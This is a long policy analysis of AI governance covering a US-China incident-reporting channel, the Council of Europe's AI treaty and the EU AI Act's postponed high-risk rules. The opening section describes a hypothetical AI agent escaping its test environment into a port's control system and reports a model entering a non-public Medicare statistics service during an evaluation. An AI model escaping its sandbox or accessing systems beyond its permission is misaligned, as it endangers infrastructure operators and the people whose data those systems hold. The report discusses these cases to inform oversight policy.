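Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and enters the control system of a Chinese port. The company has to notice the escape and then tell its own government, because the channel connects governments. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap": companies and researchers understand the most advanced models, but officials have the authority to handle a crisis. Neither government has said whether it would require companies to report incidents for the channel.

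A government can take months to learn of an AI incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An incident line between Washington and Beijing would be of little use if officials heard about an incident three months late.

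Once American officials know about an incident, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to warrant an alert. The Medicare case shows how hard it is to set a threshold. Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A threshold based on damage might exclude a similar intrusion at the port, while one based on unauthorised access to an important system could have the two governments exchanging alerts constantly.

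The officials would also have reasons to stay silent. By sending an alert, they would admit that an American company had lost control of its agent, and they might reveal what the agent can do and which software flaw it used. Chinese hackers could exploit the same flaw elsewhere before anyone repaired it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but the port's engineers would probably need the details that Washington would prefer to withhold.

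Officials in Beijing who receive the message have to judge whether it is true, since a government that had attacked the port deliberately could also call it an accident. Without an alert, though, they might assume the port was attacked deliberately, and Xiao warns that they could have little time or information to tell an accident from an attack before retaliating. Experts quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* fear that leaders would have only minutes. An alert would be most convincing if it came before the Chinese had noticed anything and explained how to stop the agent, because they could test that advice at once.

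Nothing published requires Beijing to reply, share its evidence or delay retaliation. It is also unclear how the AI channel would relate to the military crisis lines if the agent had entered a naval base instead of a commercial port.

Incidents involving Chinese models are harder to report in one respect, because most of these models are open-weight. A criminal can download one, remove its safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge. If that criminal attacks an American hospital from a third country, China would have nothing to report, even though the attack used a Chinese model. The promise to report incidents involving one's own models works best when companies run their models themselves, as the leading American ones mostly do.

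Lonergan sees the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. It has no enforcement or verification and leaves both countries free to develop whatever AI they like. By that standard, the channel could be useful even if it carried only a few messages, provided officials on both sides had practised using it.

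### Chips and other excluded subjects

Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, although Stanciuc notes that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. MacCarthy and Schonander support keeping them out. They argue that Washington should not offer better chips in return for limits on Chinese open models, or use safety talks to slow Chinese AI down. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, agrees that export controls and AI safety should be discussed separately.

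Proposals for the safety talks differ in ambition. McGuire wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, and a mechanism for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to exchange testing methods, leaving red lines until the two sides trust each other more. The September agreement is close to MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, though the channel has something in common with Triolo's. Limits on development would require a way to verify compliance, and the governments have not announced one.

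Chip controls can affect the talks even when they are not on the agenda. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Washington had eased some controls around the time of the Beijing summit, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip. But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced American AI chips. In September, Xiao had advised against this kind of timing. The meeting still went ahead, so the dispute evidently does not prevent contact between the leaders, but it may have made Chinese officials less willing to discuss details.

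Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai explains why China is suspicious. She supports cooperation on incident reports and model testing, but says China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. She also worries that "AI security" could become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. American officials also have reason to be suspicious, because Chinese officials steered the Geneva meeting towards trade.

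### Two governments or many

The case for bilateral talks is that American and Chinese developers build most of the powerful models. CICIR, a Chinese foreign policy institute, argues that only these two countries have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance. If an escaped AI agent threatened a power grid, the two governments could act without waiting for other UN members to agree on a text.

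The bilateral talks have a mixed record on speed. The two governments announced their incident channel within a week of the American proposal, while UN members took almost two years to get from promising a dialogue on AI to holding its first meeting. But the bilateral talks had lapsed for more than two years before the channel was announced, and the channel still has no published procedure. The UN dialogue's next meeting has a fixed date in May 2027, which does not depend on whether Trump and Xi are on good terms.

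Other countries have an interest in what the two powers agree. Cai wants developing countries to take part, so that a handful of advanced states do not run AI governance by themselves. The Medicare breach, which involved an American model and affected an Australian system, shows that rich countries have an interest too. Nothing in the published plan for the channel would have warned Australia. Sun proposes taking the nuclear statement to the UN, and MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks could grow into a network of specialised officials from more countries. Both ideas would widen participation after the two powers had agreed. Either would be quicker than starting with everyone, but countries that joined later would have had no part in choosing the priorities.

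The published agreements also omit individual rights. Human control of AI does not guarantee these rights, because a person can use a system they fully control to spy on critics or unfairly refuse loans. The promise in China's summary to prevent "misuse and abuse" could even work against rights, depending on who defines misuse. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a danger to the security of its regime and ruling party. Xiao's list of possible joint projects includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, a category that in China can cover political speech.

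The United States and China still have good reason to warn each other about a runaway agent, because a warning about the port would protect the people who work there, whatever either government thinks about free expression. The risk grows if the talks expand from accidents to content without a standard for protecting the people affected. Xiao suggests child protection, jobs and education as the least sensitive subjects for cooperation. Of these, child protection is the most promising for rights, since both governments have expressed concern about it and delegations from very different countries supported it in Geneva.

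## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI mainly concerns individual rights, which the published agreements between the US and China leave out. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and has had signatories from three continents since then. It does not yet bind any of them, because only the EU has ratified it.

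### What a party has to do

The Framework Convention aims to make everything people do with an AI system, from design to decommissioning, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve this, and the measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely. The treaty therefore combines a rights-based standard for harm with requirements that depend on risk.

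The words "or maintain" mean that a state whose existing laws already satisfy the treaty does not have to pass new ones. Those laws need not mention AI, so a general ban on discrimination could count.

The treaty sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The obligations attached to them vary in strength. Parties must take measures "to ensure" accountability when AI harms human rights, but they have to promote reliability only "as appropriate", and the treaty only calls on them to set up supervised environments for testing new systems. A separate article on democracy requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine elections, courts or parliaments, so a party that tries to prevent this and fails could still comply.

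Article 14, on remedies, would matter most to someone refused a loan. Parties must ensure that organisations document any system that could significantly affect human rights, that the people affected can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. The article covers decisions "substantially informed" by AI as well as those an AI system makes alone. In that respect it is wider than the GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions, since the treaty would still apply if a loan officer simply followed a score.

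But the same article requires remedies only for human rights violations, and only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require them and its legal system allows them. International law contains no general right to a loan, so the applicant would probably have to show discrimination or misuse of personal data, which is hard to do before seeing the information. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects. Under it, parties should also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

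Article 16 obliges parties to require a process for identifying, assessing and reducing risks to human rights throughout an AI system's life. The process includes monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after major changes. Those responsible should also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. For a credit-scoring system, this could mean checking refusal rates for different groups before launch and again after the bank retrains the model. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, though it is free to decide that none do.

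Each party must have at least one independent domestic body with the powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance. The only international supervisor is the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the parties' own governments. It can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining and "periodically" after that.

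According to the Council of Europe, the Conference will determine how far parties are implementing the treaty. The treaty gives it few means of doing so. The Conference cannot fine a government or order it to change a law, and it has no procedure for individual complaints. Someone refused a loan could still take a privacy case to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the much older European Convention on Human Rights.

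### Public bodies and private companies

Article 3 treats the public and private sectors differently. Every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a welfare office hires a contractor to screen benefit claims with AI, the treaty covers the contractor's system.

For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time.

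The Dutch Treaty Database records three such declarations. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The EU will apply the obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU through the AI Act, whose high-risk rules it has postponed. It added that other EU laws may contribute, which matters to borrowers because their right to an explanation comes mostly from those laws.

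Suppose Norway, the EU and Ukraine were all bound by the treaty, and a private bank in each refused the same applicant a loan. The Norwegian government would have to make sure that the applicant could get information and complain, within the limits of Article 14. In the EU, the applicant's protection would depend on EU legislation. Ukraine could argue that a looser measure, perhaps industry guidance, was appropriate. But if a public authority ran the lending scheme, Ukraine would owe the applicant the same protection as Norway would.

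The other 18 signatories can wait until ratification to choose, so no one can know yet what the treaty would mean for companies in the United States, Britain, Japan or Canada.

### Security, defence and the negotiations

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. An intelligence agency that uses AI to pick people for surveillance would not have to follow the treaty's rules on documentation and risk assessment, but it would still have to respect the right to privacy that its government has accepted elsewhere.

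Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. This exception has become more important as AI agents have grown more capable. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an Australian Medicare statistics service. Such a test might well fall under the treaty if the countries concerned were parties, but the United States has not ratified it and Australia, which helped negotiate it, has not signed.

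These compromises came out of a long negotiation among an unusually wide group. In 2019 a committee began studying whether a treaty was feasible, and in 2022 a second committee began drafting it. The 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Australia. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also contributed. The Council of Europe adopted the final text on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

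The outside groups had less access than that figure suggests. Luca Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv in January 2023 that the drafting had moved into a group open only to possible signatory states. The United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to others. Euractiv later reported that the United States wanted companies excluded unless a state opted to include them, while the European Commission wanted them included by default. Article 3 compromises by setting no default and requiring every party to declare a choice.

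The treaty's exemptions for national security and defence reflect European as well as American positions. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work. EU governments also guard their control over national security closely, and the EU's AI Act has its own national security exemption.

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law followed the drafting for civil society. On the day the treaty opened for signature, she told Reuters that its principles were so broad and full of caveats that she doubted their legal certainty and enforceability. She also called its lighter treatment of companies a double standard.

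States often attach reservations to human rights treaties, but this treaty permits only one kind, for federal states. A federal government that uses it must apply the treaty itself, but need only encourage its states or provinces to follow it in matters under their control. This could leave large gaps in the United States or Canada. Any other flexibility has to come from the treaty's text, which already allows plenty.

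### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty had ten signatories on the first day, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Montenegro followed that November, seven more signed in 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026. Albania's signature on 15 June was the twenty-first. The Council of Europe had announced no further signature or ratification by 24 November 2026.

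The European Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. The Council of Europe calls the EU the treaty's first party, although in the strict legal sense a treaty has no parties until it is in force.

The treaty enters into force once five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Its 27 countries all belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the subject falls within the EU's exclusive powers, so only the EU as a whole should join. That leaves the Council of Europe's other 19 member states to supply the three ratifications.

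| Group | Could sign | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Other states that took part in the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 | No |

The four members outside the EU that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the middle row. If Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay all ratified, the total would reach five, but the treaty would still not be in force.

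If Moldova, Norway and Canada ratify early in 2027 and Montenegro follows on 10 March, the three-month waiting period will run until 10 June. The treaty will then enter into force on the first day of the following month, 1 July 2027. Even if all four missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the earliest possible date would be 1 April 2027. A state that ratified later would have its own three-month wait.

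Slow progress is not unusual for the Council of Europe. Its 2001 treaty on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications including three from member states, took more than two and a half years to enter into force and later spread well beyond Europe. But the first five countries to ratify that treaty were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and all but Albania are now in the EU. The AI treaty can't count ratifications from such countries separately, because the EU joined as a bloc, which brought in the law of 27 countries but counts as only one ratification.

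The delay also keeps other countries out. A state that did not take part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that South Korea and Egypt called the treaty a valuable reference at a meeting in April 2026. For now, neither could sign it, and nor could Brazil, India or any country in sub-Saharan Africa.

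### What the main signatories have done since

Switzerland has publicly gone furthest with the treaty. On 12 February 2025, its government decided to ratify it, and signed it the following month. The government plans to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The draft act will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

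The bill has been delayed, though. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* scheduled it for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, gives the new date as spring 2027. Parliament can consider the bill only after the consultation, so Switzerland is unlikely to be among the first states to ratify. The Office of Communications has published a guide to help companies and trade associations write voluntary codes of conduct.

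Britain has been much less forthcoming. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when the government would ratify the treaty. The minister, Lord Leong, spoke about international leadership but gave no date, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). When Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra also gave no date. She said that the treaty "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations" and that states have broad discretion over how to implement it, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

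In a written answer that March, included in the UK Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), she had said that Britain already complies with its human rights obligations, partly through the Human Rights Act 1998. These answers make the delay harder to understand, because if ratification requires so little, the government could go ahead with it. The government had also said earlier, in a passage that Clement-Jones quoted to the minister, that ratification would enhance existing laws and measures. Officials may have found that some of those laws need changing, or ministers may see no benefit in a binding commitment that the United States has not taken on.

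Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. At the April 2026 meeting, Canada, Israel and Moldova said they were working to speed up ratification. Of these three, only Moldova would count towards the required three member states. The meeting's draft report records no such plans from Japan. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) names four people each from Canada and Japan, most of them attending online.

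The United States was represented by one economic assistant from its observer office in Strasbourg. The Biden administration had signed the treaty, and the register still lists the signature. Ratification would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of seeking it. The concessions on private companies therefore helped to win a signature that now has little practical value, and other countries can still use the loophole.

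### Guidance before the treaty applies

The April meeting was the first for a new steering committee, which is responsible for the treaty until there is a Conference of the Parties, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. The committee encourages governments to ratify the treaty and works on HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

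HUDERIA is soft law, so anyone can use it now. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, the treaty's drafting committee adopted the method in 2024 to support implementation. It starts by analysing the context in which an organisation plans to use an AI system. In October 2026 the steering committee adopted two more components, one on how to involve the people affected and one on who is responsible for what during an AI project. Guidelines for public procurement are in preparation and could be the most useful part. A town hall that buys a system for screening housing applications can rarely redesign it, but it can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not document how the system works.

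Use of HUDERIA seems modest so far. Local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended a training course in Paris in November 2026, and 30 people attended one on health in September. South Korea and Egypt told the committee they wanted to align their national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA. Several civil society organisations said they already used HUDERIA or drew on it. None of this gives anyone a legal claim, but some officials may know how to carry out an assessment before the law requires one.

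### Do human rights treaties change what states do?

Baroness Lloyd's description of the treaty is close to the best argument against it. If a treaty adds no obligations, lets states rely on their existing laws and has no court, it is hard to see why ratifying it would change anything.

Researchers have asked for decades whether older human rights treaties make a difference. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over almost forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records. But after she accounted for other differences between countries, ratification was quite often associated with a worse record than expected. She argued that a government can ratify a treaty to express a commitment, win approval for it and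 so escape pressure to make real changes, particularly when nobody monitors it closely.

Part of that result may come from how researchers measure abuse. Their scores rely heavily on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that these monitors have become stricter, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. A country could therefore improve and keep the same score. When Fariss adjusted for this, countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture showed more respect for human rights. This is still a correlation, and governments that already intend to behave better may be more willing to ratify.

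Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) has the most useful account of how a treaty could work. She thinks the pressure comes mainly from inside a country. A treaty puts an issue on the legislature's agenda, gives lawyers an argument to use in court and gives campaigners a promise to hold the government to. She found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor entrenched autocracies. People in stable democracies often have the rights already, and people in autocracies have no independent courts or free press to help them claim those rights.

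This is mildly encouraging for the Framework Convention. Its signatories include Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine, most of which are closer to that middle group than Norway or Switzerland is. An independent oversight body with real powers could be a significant change in some of them. But most of the eight are EU candidates and would have to adopt the EU's AI rules before joining, so if their laws improve, it will be hard to tell how much the treaty contributed.

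The Framework Convention has no enforcement mechanisms at the international level, which may limit its effect. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and found that agreements on trade and finance were the main exception. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make treaties on subjects such as human rights more effective.

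The Framework Convention does require reporting, which may be more useful than it sounds. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons build on research that associates reporting to human rights bodies with better practice. They describe how reporting could help officials learn where the problems are, give local groups an occasion to campaign, and lead courts and reviewers to develop the law. But under the UN treaties they studied, committees of independent experts question governments about their reports. Under the Framework Convention, governments will report to other governments, which may be reluctant to scrutinize them closely because they would have to face the same scrutiny. The Conference of the Parties can decide how reporting works, so the parties could still bring in outside experts or publish critical submissions.

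All of these studies also concern older problems, many of them abuses that officials commit directly. Their estimates are hard to apply to a bank's scoring software, where the government's failure would be not regulating a company. Simmons's mechanism applies better than the estimates do, but it needs a national law, a regulator or a court.

Switzerland is the best example so far of the treaty leading a state to write new law. The government is drafting binding rules on transparency, discrimination and supervision so that it can ratify the treaty, which is not yet in force. This is hard to reconcile with the view that ratification requires nothing new, although Switzerland might have legislated on AI anyway because of its trade with the EU. The government must still decide in the draft how far the rules apply to private companies. That decision will determine whether the treaty gives any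 new protection to, for example, someone who is refused a loan by a Swiss bank.

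## The EU AI Act and its postponement

Most of the AI Act, through which the EU plans to apply the Framework Convention to private companies, is now in effect, but the rules for high-risk systems, which contain most of its protection for individual rights, are not. An amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first were due to start. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

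### Rights as product requirements

The EU adopted the AI Act under its power to harmonise the internal market, and modelled it on product safety law. A company that makes lifts has to identify the hazards, design against them, document its work and attach the CE mark. The AI Act requires developers to treat discrimination in much the same way. It turns an applicant's right to equal treatment into a duty on the developer to check its training data for bias. The developer owes that duty mainly to a regulator, and the applicant may never know about it.

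The Act has four main sets of rules. The first bans certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on their providers (the companies that develop or sell them) and deployers (the organisations that use them). Some systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or assessing borrowers. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products the EU already regulates.

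Transparency duties apply more widely. They cover chatbots, which people might mistake for humans, and systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video, whose output must be marked as artificial (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*).

The remaining rules concern general-purpose AI models. Their developers must document each model, give information about it to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

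A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

### Building a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company develops a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain wants to use it to choose which 20 of 600 applicants to interview. From December 2027, a new tool like this will have to meet the Act's high-risk rules.

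The company first has to classify the tool. The Act's list of sensitive uses, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces, includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. But a system that profiles people, such as a tool that scores applicants on their personal data, is always high-risk.

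The company then has to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the tool is in use. If it trains the tool on the chain's past hiring decisions, for example, the tool may learn to mark down applicants with career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers. To find such a bias, the company might need data on applicants' health or ethnic origin, which EU law normally restricts. The Act allows the company to use this data where strictly necessary, if it limits access to the data and deletes it once it has corrected the bias.

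The tool must also keep automatic logs, be suitably accurate and come with instructions that explain its limits. The company must design it so that a person can understand and override its rankings.

For most of the listed uses, no outside body has to check any of this before the tool goes on sale. The provider assesses its own product, signs a declaration that it complies, attaches the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. A regulator can investigate later, and the provider must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

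### Using it

The supermarket chain has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure the data it enters is relevant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

Human oversight is probably the duty most likely to become a formality. The Act requires the tool's design to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. But a recruiter with one afternoon to review 600 applications has a strong incentive to interview the tool's top 20 without reading the rest.

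The chain could also take on the provider's duties without intending to. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* covers when a deployer or modifier becomes the provider. This can happen if the chain substantially modifies the tool, or if it uses a general chatbot not sold for recruitment to rank CVs. In the second case, the chatbot's developer would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

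Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the regulator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

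The supermarket chain is therefore exempt, but a city council using the same tool to hire clerks would not be. A bank would have to assess its loan-scoring system but not the tool it uses to pick its own staff. This distinction is hard to justify on rights-based grounds, since losing a job opportunity can hurt someone as much as losing a loan. The chain would probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which covers some of the same issues.

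### What a rejected applicant can demand

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an applicant whom the tool ranks 350th can ask the chain for an explanation if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their rights. The chain must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions, this right also applies when a recruiter made the final choice based on the ranking.

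The applicant can also complain to the regulator that supervises AI products. The regulator has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, an interview or compensation.

For those, the applicant has to turn to older laws. If the chain rejected everyone below 20th place without reviewing their applications, the applicant can demand under the GDPR that a person reconsider the application. This right may apply even if a recruiter signed off on the rejections. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, and a lawyer could argue the same about a ranking.

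Equality law offers compensation, but the applicant must first present facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the same court ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. If a regulator or court obtained the logs and documentation the AI Act requires, they could therefore be more useful to the applicant than the Act's right to an explanation.

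The EU did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. The article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so an applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably fail.

Many will fail after that date too, because the Act largely exempts older systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes employers, so it seems to remove the applicant's right to an explanation as well. Public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but private employers keep it indefinitely. Software changes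 often, so providers and regulators will probably argue about which updates count as significant.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, which published the regulation on 24 July. (A briefing from Parliament's own research service puts the adoption on 29 May.)

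| Date | What starts to apply | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; most penalties | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models; most other remaining rules | |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on sale | Ban: new. Marking: 2 August 2026 |
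| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems used by public authorities | |

Much has therefore changed since 2 August 2026, even for job applicants. If the supermarket chain interviews them with a chatbot, they must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The Commission can now fine the developer of the model behind the chatbot, and national regulators can enforce the rules that already apply.

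The Omnibus also eased several duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", the knowledge to use AI competently. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can write simpler technical documentation. AI in machinery will follow the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add comparable safety requirements. The Commission can also waive particular high-risk duties for products covered by safety laws that give at least equal protection.

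Under a less noticed change, an equality body that suspects the ranking tool of discriminating must request the AI Act documentation from the product regulator, which obtains it from the company if necessary. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly. The change could spare companies duplicate requests, but it requires investigators to go through another office to get the documentation.

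Other changes strengthen the Act. Providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk may now process sensitive data to detect discrimination, under the same strict conditions. The Commission's AI Office became the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties. If a large model developer sold a supermarket a CV-ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national regulator would supervise the supermarket.

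The new ban covers AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to products made for this purpose, such as "nudification" apps, and to general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users violate the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. The ban does more for individual rights than anything else in the Omnibus, and it took effect less than five months after the regulation was signed.

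### Missing standards and missing regulators

The official reason for the delay is that companies had no practical way to comply. The high-risk rules are general, and they require "appropriate" accuracy, for example, without defining how much is enough. Technical standards are supposed to provide such details. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the Official Journal, regulators presume that the company complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

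The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then an extended one in August 2025. The Commission made its request more than a year before the EU finished the Act and amended the request to match the final text only in June 2025, so the organisations spent much of the time working towards a law that was still changing.

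The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month. A company therefore had a harmonised standard for organising its quality checks but none for testing its ranking tool for bias.

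This explains why many companies wanted more time, but it does not show that the EU had to give it to them. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that standards are voluntary, because a company can prove compliance in other ways. The law does need regulators, and several governments were late in appointing them, which Caroli considers the more substantial cause. The legislators give both reasons in the regulation, although public debate has mostly blamed the standards organisations.

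The rules for general-purpose models also started on time in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, since the Commission had not requested them. Developers used a code of practice instead. Such a code was easier to arrange for a few large developers than it would have been for thousands of companies selling hiring tools, exam software and medical devices. Still, it shows that the EU had alternatives to a delay.

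The European Commission originally proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But the rules will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are missing, unless the EU postpones them again.

The late standards also raise a question about rights, because the people who write them will help decide how much bias is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the Commission oversees this work. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* sets out the complaint, which concerns whether the standards organisations are open, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman's *Commission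 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency. Opening the process to more groups might slow it down further, but standards shaped only by industry would protect rights poorly.

### Lobbying, competitiveness and Washington

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly called for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk rules only.

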